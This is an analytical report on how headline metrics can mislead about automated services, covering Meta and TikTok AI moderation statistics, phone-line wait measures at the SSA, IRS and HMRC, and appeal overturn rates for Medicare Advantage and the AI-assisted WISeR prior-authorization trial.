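These averages are much smaller than the gains Meta announced in March, which were presumably among its best results. They would still be valuable across billions of posts, but their meaning depends on what Meta counts as an error. Suppose human reviewers see 1,000 violations among a larger number of harmless posts. They catch 700, miss 300 and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts, making 400 errors in total. A model that catches 10% more violations finds 770 and misses 230. If it also makes 13% fewer errors overall, its total is 348, of which 118 must be wrongful removals. The model would do better than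 the reviewers on both of Meta's measures but wrongly remove 18 more harmless posts.

If Meta counts only wrongful removals as errors, the number of errors in this example would fall from 100 to 87. Separate figures for misses and wrongful removals would show which description is right.

Employees who spoke to the Financial Times objected that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly hid them from other users. They also thought Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate metrics for the models' performance, which Meta denied. The published precision figures stayed about level on Facebook and rose on Instagram, so they don't show a surge in wrongful removals. But a measure based on removals might not count posts that Meta hides without removing.

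During the transition, Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation. A test result for one model may not hold for another, so Meta would need to repeat the comparison with reviewers after the switch.

An average can also hide differences between languages, much as Taobao's overall rating hid the drop in ratings for chats the AI handled. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. This could help users whose languages had received little attention. The Oversight Board warned companies in 2024 not to judge a model by combined tests that give English too much weight. In March 2026 the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the new systems' possible benefits in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, including fewer wrongful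 removals and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They asked Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

### When the measuring changes

The best published evidence that language models improved Meta's moderation concerns nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. Their prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Precision did not fall over the same period, so Meta does not seem to have caused the drop by removing posts indiscriminately.

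However, Meta's measure of prevalence has changed repeatedly. Better training can raise the figure by helping reviewers notice more violations in the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in the figure for violent content on Facebook to such training. In the second quarter of 2025, nudity on Instagram appeared to increase because of improved measurement, and Meta said actual views of it had not gone up. Training and new review procedures again raised the figures for several categories in the third quarter. In the fourth, they raised the figure for nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

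Better training probably made the newer figures more accurate, but it also means they can't be compared directly with those from earlier quarters. A real increase would have been hard to distinguish from the effect of training, and Meta did not publish estimates from the old and new procedures side by side.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it had also begun using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. The next enforcement report was the one that showed nudity falling on Facebook. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 sampled views contain nudity that breaks the rules, and the old labelling process finds them all. If the new process misses 30 of them, measured prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.07%, about the fall that Meta reported, without any additional removals. The report contains no evidence that this happened, and it shows violent content rising, so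 the new method can't simply be lowering every figure. But the report does not show how much of the fall in nudity would remain under the old method.

Using AI both to enforce the rules and to measure prevalence creates another risk. If a model misses a coded insult, the post stays up. A similar model that labels the sample may miss the same insult, and the post will then be left out of the prevalence estimate. Human reviewers have blind spots too, but if a platform replaces them in enforcement and keeps them for measurement, they may catch errors that a similar model would miss.

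AI labelling also has advantages. It is cheap enough to use on much larger samples, which would make estimates for small countries and rare violations more reliable. It also spares people from looking at disturbing images. Meta could keep these advantages and reassure outsiders by having people label a random part of the same sample and publishing both results.

### TikTok and the European data

TikTok has also cut moderation jobs while relying more on AI. It laid off several hundred people in Malaysia in October 2024, many of them moderators, and in August 2025 it put several hundred trust and safety jobs in Britain at risk. Its enforcement reports let readers compare the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, both before the British cuts.

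| | January–March 2024 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 167 million | 211 million |
| Removed by automation | 129 million (77%) | 184 million (87%) |
| Later reinstated | 6.0 million (3.6%) | 7.5 million (3.6%) |

As TikTok automated a larger share of removals, the share of videos it reinstated stayed the same. If the software had been much worse than the people it replaced, reinstatements should have increased, as they did at YouTube in 2020. This is mildly encouraging, but TikTok restores a wrongly removed video only if a user appeals or the company discovers the error itself. The figures also exclude harmful videos that neither people nor software removed.

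The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a reason for each decision to remove or restrict content. All but the smallest platforms must also submit these reasons to a public database and disclose there whether they used automation. Large platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong, although they calculate these themselves.

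Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. A considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. Even perfect records would cover only the posts a platform acted on, which is also a limitation of the proactive rate.

European users can also take a dispute to an independent body. According to the European Commission, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These disputes are a tiny and unrepresentative share of all moderation decisions, so they can't show how often automated moderation makes mistakes.

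Meta's (2026) report under the EU's code on disinformation is more useful because it includes both the number of fake accounts Meta acted against and an estimate of how many remained. Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, a 59% increase. Over the same period, its estimate of fake accounts rose from about 4% of daily users to 5%. Meta may have faced a larger wave of new fake accounts and stopped most of them, but the increase in enforcement did not mean that users encountered fewer fakes.

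## What auditors found behind public phone-line figures

Outsiders checking Meta's or TikTok's figures depend mostly on what the companies publish. Public agencies answer to auditors, who can obtain the underlying records, recalculate published figures and ask for unpublished ones. Auditors and official watchdogs recently examined the phone lines of the US Social Security Administration and the American and British tax authorities. All three agencies had moved callers towards automated services and published headline figures that left out many of the people who had called.

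### Callers who waited zero minutes

In mid-2025, staff working for Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Social Security Administration's national number to see how long it took to reach an employee without a callback. Nextgov reports that they waited an average of an hour and 45 minutes and that many of their calls were dropped. The agency's average speed of answer for June was 13.3 minutes. Warren asked the agency's inspector general to investigate.

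Much of the gap comes from how the agency counts callbacks, which the SSA Office of the Inspector General describes in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). If a caller asks for an employee and the expected wait is more than five minutes, the system offers to call back. When calculating the average wait, the agency counts zero minutes for callers who accept the first offer, however long the callback takes, and only the time on hold for those who accept a later one. The average leaves out callers who hang up or get a busy message.

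In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, employees handled 9.3 million calls from people who held and 23.8 million through callbacks. Nextgov puts the average wait of those who held at 59 minutes, which fits the monthly figures in the audit. With every callback counted as zero, the average is

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1 ≈ 17 minutes

This figure is close to the 15.9 minutes the agency reported. The audit found that the average wait for a callback was 108.6 minutes, slightly less than Nextgov's figure of 111 minutes. Including the full wait for callbacks raises the overall average to about 95 minutes.

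That figure overstates the burden, because someone waiting for a callback can do other things. The Social Security Administration defines average speed of answer as time spent actively waiting on hold, and the inspector general recalculated it from the call data and found it accurate. But the agency's press release about the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), called this measure the "average wait time". That description would have badly misled someone planning to call during a lunch break in September 2025.

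| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average wait of callers who held | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

Between October and September, average speed of answer fell by 45%, the wait on hold by 63% and the wait for a callback by 43%. Because both waits fell, greater use of callbacks does not explain the improvement, though it can lower the average by itself. The headline figure was far too low all year, but it correctly showed that waits were falling, and it understated the improvement for people who stayed on hold.

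The agency had published the hold and callback waits in the spring of 2025 and removed them by July. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told House lawmakers that such figures were "discouraging" and might dissuade people from calling, KFF Health News reported. In 2026 the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research institute, wrote in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* that the agency still did not publish them.

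Bisignano told Congress in June 2026 that the average had dropped below five minutes in May, according to The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* That may well be another real improvement. But if 28% of the callers who reached an employee had waited on hold, as in fiscal 2025, a five-minute average would mean those callers held for about 18 minutes on average.

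### Thirty-five million automated calls

The agency also reported that it had served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65% more than the year before. This total includes every call that an employee or an automated service handled. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025, or 35 million over the year. Subtracting the automated calls leaves about 37.5 million handled by employees in fiscal 2024 and 33 million in fiscal 2025, a drop of about 12%. The whole increase in the total therefore came from automation. This estimate is rough because the inspector general did not check the 2024 data.

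The 2025 count may also be too high. Until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses instead of calls, so it counted a caller twice if they asked about a replacement card and then about an office location. The inspector general accepted the monthly figures for automated calls from May onwards, but did not say in the audit whether the agency corrected the year's total.

The agency offered a survey only to callers who had spoken with an employee, and 87% of those who responded said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Callers who dealt only with automation could leave feedback on the agency's website, but it collects comments about all the agency's services together. The agency did review transcripts of automated calls to look for problems, but the audit contains no resolution rate for those calls. The bot answers 74 frequently asked questions, so it could probably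 help someone who wants a replacement card, but not John McGing with his question about overpayments.

Between May and September, another 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system without responding to it or completing a task. At the usual monthly rate, that is about one hang-up for every four calls that automation handled. A caller who answered a prompt, heard something irrelevant and hung up might not be among the 3.8 million, and could count as served.

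Only about 58% of attempts to reach an employee succeeded. Callers abandoned 21.3 million calls in the queue, and about 3 million more calls got a busy message. The abandoned calls include callbacks that the agency canceled because it hadn't made them by the end of the day, and callbacks where the person missed three return calls. Someone who tried on Monday and got through on Tuesday counts as two attempts, so the share of people who eventually got through was probably higher than 58%.

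### New software or more staff

The inspector general credited the improvement to a new phone platform and changes in staffing. The old platform could hold about 12,000 calls across all queues before callers got busy messages, while some single queues on the new one could hold 40,000. In July 2025 the agency also began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the phone line. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, which suggests the extra staff made a large difference.

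However, the average had already fallen from 29.7 minutes in January to 13.3 in June, while the number of phone staff shrank by 10%. Automation may have helped, but demand had also eased. It had surged early in the year, after a new law changed the benefits of more than 3 million people. In March, the rate of busy messages reached 29%, and turning callers away shortens the queue for everyone else. Because these changes happened at about the same time, and no comparable group of callers stayed on the old system, the audit can't show how much of the improvement came from the bot.

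The transfers may also have hurt other services. The inspector general did not examine the field offices. The agency's management told the auditors that it was monitoring these offices and had found no major problems so far. The agency also says the average wait for visitors there fell by nearly 30% from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities cites reports that the agency moved another 500 field office employees to the phones in December 2025, and in January 2026 moved 800 employees who processed claims and other requests. It also cites a Washington Post report that local offices had more than 12 million transactions waiting. If claims take longer because the people who process them are answering phones, more people will call to ask about their claims, which is failure demand.

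### The tax agency's Level of Service

For the 2024 filing season, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reported a "Level of Service" of 88% and an average wait of three minutes. The agency's inspector general (TIGTA) found that both figures covered only 33 phone lines, which handled about two-thirds of the calls staff answered. TIGTA (2025) warned that people who expect this level of service may hang up in frustration when they don't get it.

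The figures also covered the months when the IRS tries hardest to answer the phone and temporarily moves employees from other jobs to help. CPA Practice Advisor (2025) reports that Level of Service on these lines fell from 92% in January 2024 to 48% in June.

Level of Service is meant to show how often callers who want an employee reach one. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), by the official who represents taxpayers within the IRS, gives the formula, which in simplified form is

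Level of Service = (answered calls + information messages) ÷ (answered calls + information messages + failed calls)

Failed calls include those that get a busy signal, are disconnected, or end when the caller hangs up while waiting for an employee. They don't include calls where the person gives up before joining a queue.

In fiscal 2025, Level of Service was about 87% in the filing season and 60% over the full year. On the phone lines this measure covers, employees answered about 19 million of more than 70 million calls, or 27%. The 27% isn't a fair measure of service, since many callers may have wanted only automated information. But Level of Service overstates how well callers were served if many of them gave up on the menus.

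Keeping a score high can also leave other work undone. IRS systems don't let phone staff process paper between calls, and the staff sat idle for about 1.3 million hours in fiscal 2025. Some idle time is needed to keep waits short, but during that year's filing season 2.6 million amended returns and almost 750,000 letters were waiting. People whose letters went unanswered then called to ask why. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that people will neglect work that isn't rewarded.

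An answered call may not solve the problem either. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026), auditors listened to a random sample of 200 calls recorded between February and May 2025. They judged that 52 callers (26%) had not received good service. In 22 cases, the call dropped, the employee ended it too early, or a promised transfer never happened. In 20, the employee kept the caller on hold too long, and in 14, the employee gave inaccurate information or sent the caller to the wrong department. Level of Service would normally count these calls as answered.

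All of these callers had spoken to people, and about 7% of the calls involved inaccurate information. A fair test of a tax bot would compare it with this record rather than with perfect service.

#### Voicebots on the tax lines

In fiscal 2025, the IRS sent 23.4 million callers on its main line for individual taxpayers to a voicebot, and 62% of them went on to an employee, which implies a containment rate of at most 38%. Separate voicebots run by the division for small businesses and the self-employed appear to have had a containment rate of 2.98%. Callers who transferred had to explain their problem again because the system could not pass on what they had told the bot.

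The IRS asked some users whether the information its bots gave them was useful. Between January and August 2025, 80% of responses about the chatbot were negative, compared with 60% for the voicebot that checks amended returns and 49% for the one that checks refunds. These figures aren't error rates, because a taxpayer who learns that a refund is late may call an accurate answer unhelpful, and dissatisfied people may be more likely to respond. But the results are poor enough that the IRS should find out how often the bots are wrong.

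A second measure, "Level of Service (Automation)", stood at 70.5% for most of fiscal 2025. It adds calls completed by automated services to both the top and the bottom of the formula. Suppose employees answer 60 of 100 calls and the other 40 fail, for a score of 60%. If a bot completes 35 additional calls, the score rises to 95 out of 135, or 70%, even though the same 40 calls still fail. The higher score is deserved if the bot helped those 35 callers, but the formula includes completed calls whether or not the callers got help. In early 2025, the Taxpayer Advocate Service was discussing with IRS staff whether to count automated calls in Level of Service itself. It expected that measure to improve once AI was in place.

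The IRS told TIGTA that Level of Service "does not provide information to determine taxpayer experience when calling", according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS should be more transparent when communicating phone service metrics, report says*. In January 2026 it replaced the measure with an "Assistor Service Rate", which also covers live chats. By October it planned to add a "Customer Response Rate" that would also include paper cases, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. Counting paper cases would give managers less reason to neglect them. But the planned rate counts an answered call or a closed case as a resolved inquiry, and the Advocate wants the IRS to check whether the taxpayer's problem was solved.

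Even a flawed metric can show a decline. In the 2026 filing season, after the IRS cut its workforce, Level of Service fell to 73% and the average wait on the same lines rose to eight minutes, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*. The measure does not cover two of the three busiest lines, where callers had considerable difficulty getting help.

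### Calls sent online in Britain

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), has been trying to move people online since at least 2012. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) found that about a third of calls in 2023–24 ended after a recorded message pointed the caller to other services, up from about a quarter in earlier years. Some messages let the caller stay on the line, while others ended the call. HMRC could not track customers from the phone to its website, so it didn't know how many solved their problem there. Of callers who heard such a message, 28% were satisfied, compared with 63% of those who spoke to an adviser.

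In surveys, 88% of people who used online services said they had achieved what they needed that day, compared with 71% of those who spoke to an adviser, although the online queries were probably simpler. The auditors tested HMRC's chatbot with sample queries and found that about half would still need an adviser.

HMRC classed 72% of its calls as failure demand, up from 65% five years earlier. The figure includes calls caused by customers' own mistakes and calls from people chasing a reply before it was due. The increase doesn't prove that HMRC was failing more often. If 65 of every 100 calls are failure demand and 10 of the other 35 move online, the share becomes 65 out of 90, or 72%. HMRC expected the share to keep rising as simple queries moved online. The National Audit Office recommended separate figures for problems caused by HMRC and by customers, and a target for reducing the total.

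HMRC's published waiting times, like those of the Social Security Administration, left out people who gave up. In 2022–23 the published average was 16 minutes 24 seconds. The auditors included the time spent on abandoned calls and got an average of 20 minutes 28 seconds for each call an adviser handled. HMRC also cut off anyone who had waited 70 minutes, which happened to 43,690 callers in 11 months of 2023–24.

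For three months in 2023, HMRC closed its helpline for people who file their own tax returns. It expected its reported phone performance to improve because fewer people would try to reach an adviser. Suppose advisers answer 67 of every 100 attempts to reach them, which was about HMRC's rate that year. If a closure prevents 20 of those attempts and the freed staff answer enough other calls to keep the total at 67, the rate rises to 84%, just short of HMRC's 85% target, even though no more people get through.

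HMRC considered the closure a success because it freed 350 staff for other work and HMRC saw no harm to tax filing or payment. These outcomes matter more to the government than to a taxpayer who needs advice, and HMRC did not adequately assess the effect on customers. Some tax advice organisations had more people asking them for help. In March 2024 HMRC announced further closures, then halted them a day later after criticism.

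The savings in staff time were also smaller than the fall in calls suggested. Advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than in 2019–20, but spent only 6% less time on them because the average call took 21% longer. Automation may have taken over the easy queries, as HMRC intended, but advisers may also have become less efficient, or customers may have raised several problems at once when they finally got through. HMRC could not tell how much each of these contributed. The National Audit Office advised it to plan staff cuts only after improvements to its online services had taken effect and it could estimate the savings with confidence.

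## What appeals reveal about denied claims

When an insurer refuses to pay for care, an appeal produces a second decision on the same request, which can be compared with the first. No such comparison is possible when a caller gives up on a phone line, because nobody finds out whether staying on would have helped.

The best-documented case is Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, and more than half of its members now belong to a private Medicare Advantage plan. Medicare pays these plans a fixed monthly amount per member, so a plan keeps more money when it pays for less care.

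### Nineteen insurers in one month

After leaving the hospital, some patients need a short stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing care and therapy. Nearly all Medicare Advantage plans require prior authorization for such a stay. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a study of how 19 insurers handled requests for this authorization. These insurers covered about 86% of people in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians who work in nursing homes and similar settings.

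*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2026) uses data from June 2024. Insurers denied 12% of prior authorization requests overall, with rates from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group that also works for other insurers. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. People who already lived in a nursing home had the highest denial rate, at 40%. The inspector general recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, find out why.

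Patients who won their appeals still had their care delayed. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that patients who appealed waited about six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more. Many patients spent the wait in a hospital bed. The overturn rate counts a successful appeal as a success for the patient, but an outcome measure would also record how late the care began.

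### Between 2% and 11%

At the study's rates, insurers would deny 1,200 of every 10,000 requests. Patients would appeal 216 of those denials, and the insurers would reverse 205. Nobody would look again at the 984 denials that patients didn't appeal.

The insurers therefore reversed at least 17% of their denials, which is about 2% of all requests:

0.12 × 0.18 × 0.95 ≈ 0.021

If the denials that nobody appealed were just as weak as the appealed ones, 95% of all denials would have failed on appeal, or about 11% of all requests:

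0.12 × 0.95 ≈ 0.114

The truth could be anywhere in between, depending on how many of the 984 would have failed.

| Share of unappealed denials that would have failed on appeal | Weak denials per 10,000 requests | Share of all denials | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 17% | 2% |
| A quarter | 451 | 38% | 5% |
| Half | 697 | 58% | 7% |
| 95% | 1,140 | 95% | 11% |

The 11% figure is probably too high, because people choose which denials to appeal. Hospital staff who help with appeals presumably concentrate on the cases they expect to win, so more of the remaining denials would be correct. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal either. The Medicare Rights Center often hears from people who don't know how to begin or can't wait for an answer. A random audit of unappealed denials could show how many strong cases go unappealed, which appeal records can't.

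Even the 2% can include cases where the reviewer made no mistake. A doctor may leave out therapy notes that show why a patient needs the facility, then add them on appeal. The insurer could have been right both times, given the records it had. The service would still have failed the patient, who waited six days for care that met the rules.

Insurers may also reverse denials on appeal to protect their quality ratings. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's star rating, a published quality score. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse a denial rather than take that risk. Some reversals may therefore involve borderline cases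 that the insurer still thinks it was entitled to refuse.

Both calculations also leave out requests that doctors never made because they expected a refusal, and requests that insurers approved but should have denied.

### A lower overturn rate with more reversals

The inspector general published a companion report on the same day, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. It covers two kinds of care that are more expensive. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke, and long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions for weeks at a time. The first three rows of the table give KFF's summary of the two reports, and the other rows are derived from those three.

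| | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Overturn rate | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Reversed denials as a share of all denials | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Reversed denials as a share of all requests | 2% | 7% | 8% |
| The same share if unappealed denials were as weak as appealed ones | 11% | 23% | 23% |

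Insurers did worst on skilled nursing facilities by overturn rate, but they reversed only about two denials per 100 requests for those facilities, compared with about seven for rehabilitation and eight for long-term care hospitals. The overturn rate is lower for those two more expensive kinds of care partly because insurers denied many more requests, including many denials that they successfully defended on appeal. A manager could therefore meet a target for the overturn rate without helping patients, by upholding more denials on appeal.

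The lower rates don't prove that most of these denials were right, since the insurers were ruling on their own decisions. Doctors and insurers may also have more room to disagree about whether a patient needs intensive rehabilitation or could manage in a skilled nursing facility. In 2023 traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, paid an average of $24,000 for a rehabilitation stay and $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay, so insurers have a financial reason to prefer skilled nursing.

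Across insurers, overturn rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%, and denial rates for long-term care hospitals ranged from 8% to 80%. Fierce Healthcare's *OIG* identifies Aetna, CVS Health's insurance arm, as the insurer with the 80% denial rate. Unless their patients differed enormously, some insurers were refusing care that others would have considered necessary, or some were paying for care that patients didn't need.

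### The insurers' case

Insurers argue that prior authorization holds down costs by preventing unnecessary treatment, and some evidence supports this. In 2014, traditional Medicare began testing prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips. The test saved about $650 million over four years, and Medicare extended the program nationwide after the test met its requirements.

NBC News Clone's *Medicare Advantage plans denied prior authorization requests at unusually high rates*, an adapted copy of an NBC News story, includes the companies' responses to the two reports. Aetna said it reviews requests promptly and offers a clear appeals process. UnitedHealthcare and Humana did not immediately respond. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, had announced in April 2026 that leading plans had dropped 11% of their prior authorizations. Dropping them for services a plan nearly always approves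 saves doctors a lot of paperwork, but it wouldn't help patients who need the kinds of care in the inspector general's reports.

Doctors cause some denials by leaving out documents or entering the wrong billing codes. Meredith Freed, a Medicare policy specialist at KFF, made this point but thought the unusually high denial rates seemed to undercut it. If poor paperwork were the main cause, insurers that deal with the same kinds of hospitals should have had fairly similar denial rates. An insurer that reverses 95% of appealed denials could also request missing documents before denying a claim.

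### Why KFF's two sets of figures differ

KFF has also published figures for all types of care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses counts that insurers must send to CMS. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 2025 and uses percentages that insurers had to post on their own websites for the first time.

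| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Whole market | Six large insurers, with 69% of members |
| Requests | All | Standard (non-urgent) |
| Average weighted by | Requests | Members |
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 12% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Overturn rate | 80.7% | 67% |

In 2024, insurers fully or partly reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal, or 0.7% of all requests. Another 3.6 million denials went unappealed. If those had been appealed and reversed at the same rate, reversals would have made up 6.2% of all requests.

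The 2024 rate and the 12% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that denials rose by more than half in 2025. The 2024 rate includes urgent requests, which insurers denied slightly less often, and the 12% excludes them. A combined rate also depends on whether insurers are weighted by requests or by members. In 2024 UnitedHealth received one request per member and denied 12.8% of them, while its competitor Elevance received three per member and denied 4.2%. If each had 100 members, UnitedHealth would deny about 13 of 100 requests, and Elevance about 13 of 300. Their combined denial rate would be 6.4% if each request counted equally, but 8.5% if each member did.

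The example also shows that a denial rate can be a poor measure of what members experience. UnitedHealth's rate was three times as high, yet members of the two companies received almost the same number of denials. A company that requires approval for many routine services will have a low denial rate because it approves most of them.

The two overturn rates aren't comparable either. The 2024 rate includes partial reversals and appeals of urgent requests. The 2025 rate covers only standard requests, and CMS instructs insurers to combine their own appeal decisions with those of outside reviewers. Some of the fall from 80.7% to 67% may be real, but the published figures can't show how much.

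The design of the appeals process may also affect overturn rates. In 2025, insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the individual plans sold on the federal HealthCare.gov marketplace. Neither programme automatically sends upheld denials to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review may lead Medicare Advantage plans to examine appeals more closely. A high overturn rate can therefore suggest that the appeals process works, even though it raises doubts about the original denials.

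### What insurers don't have to publish

The rules behind the 2025 figures do not require insurers to publish how many requests or appeals they received, which types of care they refused, or why. An insurer that reports an overturn rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. An average that includes millions of routine requests can also hide a 54% denial rate for rehabilitation.

Insurers must publish their response times. The median for standard requests was only about one day, a speed that KFF attributes partly to electronic systems and AI. The median mostly reflects the many requests that insurers approve quickly, and it leaves out the days a patient spends appealing a quick denial. Faster software could therefore improve the median without getting a wrongly refused patient into a nursing facility any sooner.

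CMS has proposed making insurers publish the underlying counts and the share of requests that remain denied after appeal, but not figures for each type of care. It is collecting more detailed data from Medicare Advantage plans in a voluntary pilot and intends to make this mandatory from 2027, although KFF expects the data to take several years to become available. The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which was still open in late 2026.

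Even those records might not show what role AI played. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

### What the figures can't show about algorithms

In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, attributes naviHealth's decisions to an algorithm. The news site STAT has reported that naviHealth uses AI to examine patients' needs, and naviHealth's nH Predict software is the subject of a lawsuit. But the inspector general's published findings compare companies and don't separate denials that involved an algorithm from those that didn't.

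The companies may have differed in other ways. naviHealth's patients may have been less sick, or the insurers that hired it may have wanted stricter reviews. For-profit insurers denied more requests than nonprofit ones, which suggests that money influenced some decisions regardless of which tools reviewers used. Insurers that did their own reviews may have used AI too. According to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, 84% of insurers in one survey reported using AI or machine learning for purposes that included prior authorization.

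Insurers also reversed most of the other companies' denials that patients appealed. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied a higher share than average, so it issued about 58% of all denials. If patients appealed its denials about as often as the other companies', insurers must have reversed around 92% of the other companies' appealed denials, compared with 97% of naviHealth's. Removing naviHealth's software would therefore probably have left most of the problem in place. The study can't show whether the software made matters slightly worse, had no effect or prevented some mistakes, because it doesn't compare these requests with similar ones that people reviewed without software.

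### A federal trial of AI-supported review

In January 2026, CMS began testing AI-supported prior authorization in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization before. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers six states and began with 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Each state has one technology company that handles the requests. A human clinician must review every denial.

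CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves, which *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) puts at up to 20%. The companies receive nothing for a denial that is overturned on appeal. This protects patients only if enough of them appeal, and in 2022 patients and doctors appealed 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare. Doctors can also resubmit a request, and the company loses its payment if Medicare eventually pays the claim. The incentive to deny is therefore strongest where doctors and patients are most likely to give up. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the trial, found that low quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5% to 10%.

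#### A slow start

The companies were supposed to answer within three days. The records EFF obtained show many late responses, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that in February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and said they had not affected its clinical reviews.

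In Ohio, Innovaccer's software was so far behind schedule that the company told CMS it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. These approvals would make the trial look generous, although nobody had checked whether patients needed the treatment.

The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by a critic of the trial, includes an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, which found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange were taking four to eight. The report also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. The trial's reviewers denied his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, after his doctor appealed. He could walk again after the injection. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients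 and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that Bill Curry, a cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours for his injections, did not learn that he needed approval until he had arrived at a clinic in Oklahoma. These cases show how delays can harm patients, but not how many patients had similar trouble.

#### Counting the denials

Published denial counts conflict. EFF reports that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Terzo, citing records from the same lawsuit, reports 5,944 denials by two companies over three months. According to EFF, Virtix, the company in Washington State, denied more requests than it approved. CMS questioned Virtix's pattern of denials in March.

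Approval figures from Texas hint at how much human review matters. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and that the share rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians approved more than half of the requests that failed the first check, though it isn't clear whether software alone made that check. The final denial rate of 16% was lower than the 22.9% in 2024 under traditional Medicare's older prior authorization rules, which also target services prone to overuse. The Medicare Policy Initiative points out that approval rates in Medicare Advantage are higher than in Texas, often above 90%. Those rates include many routine services, however.

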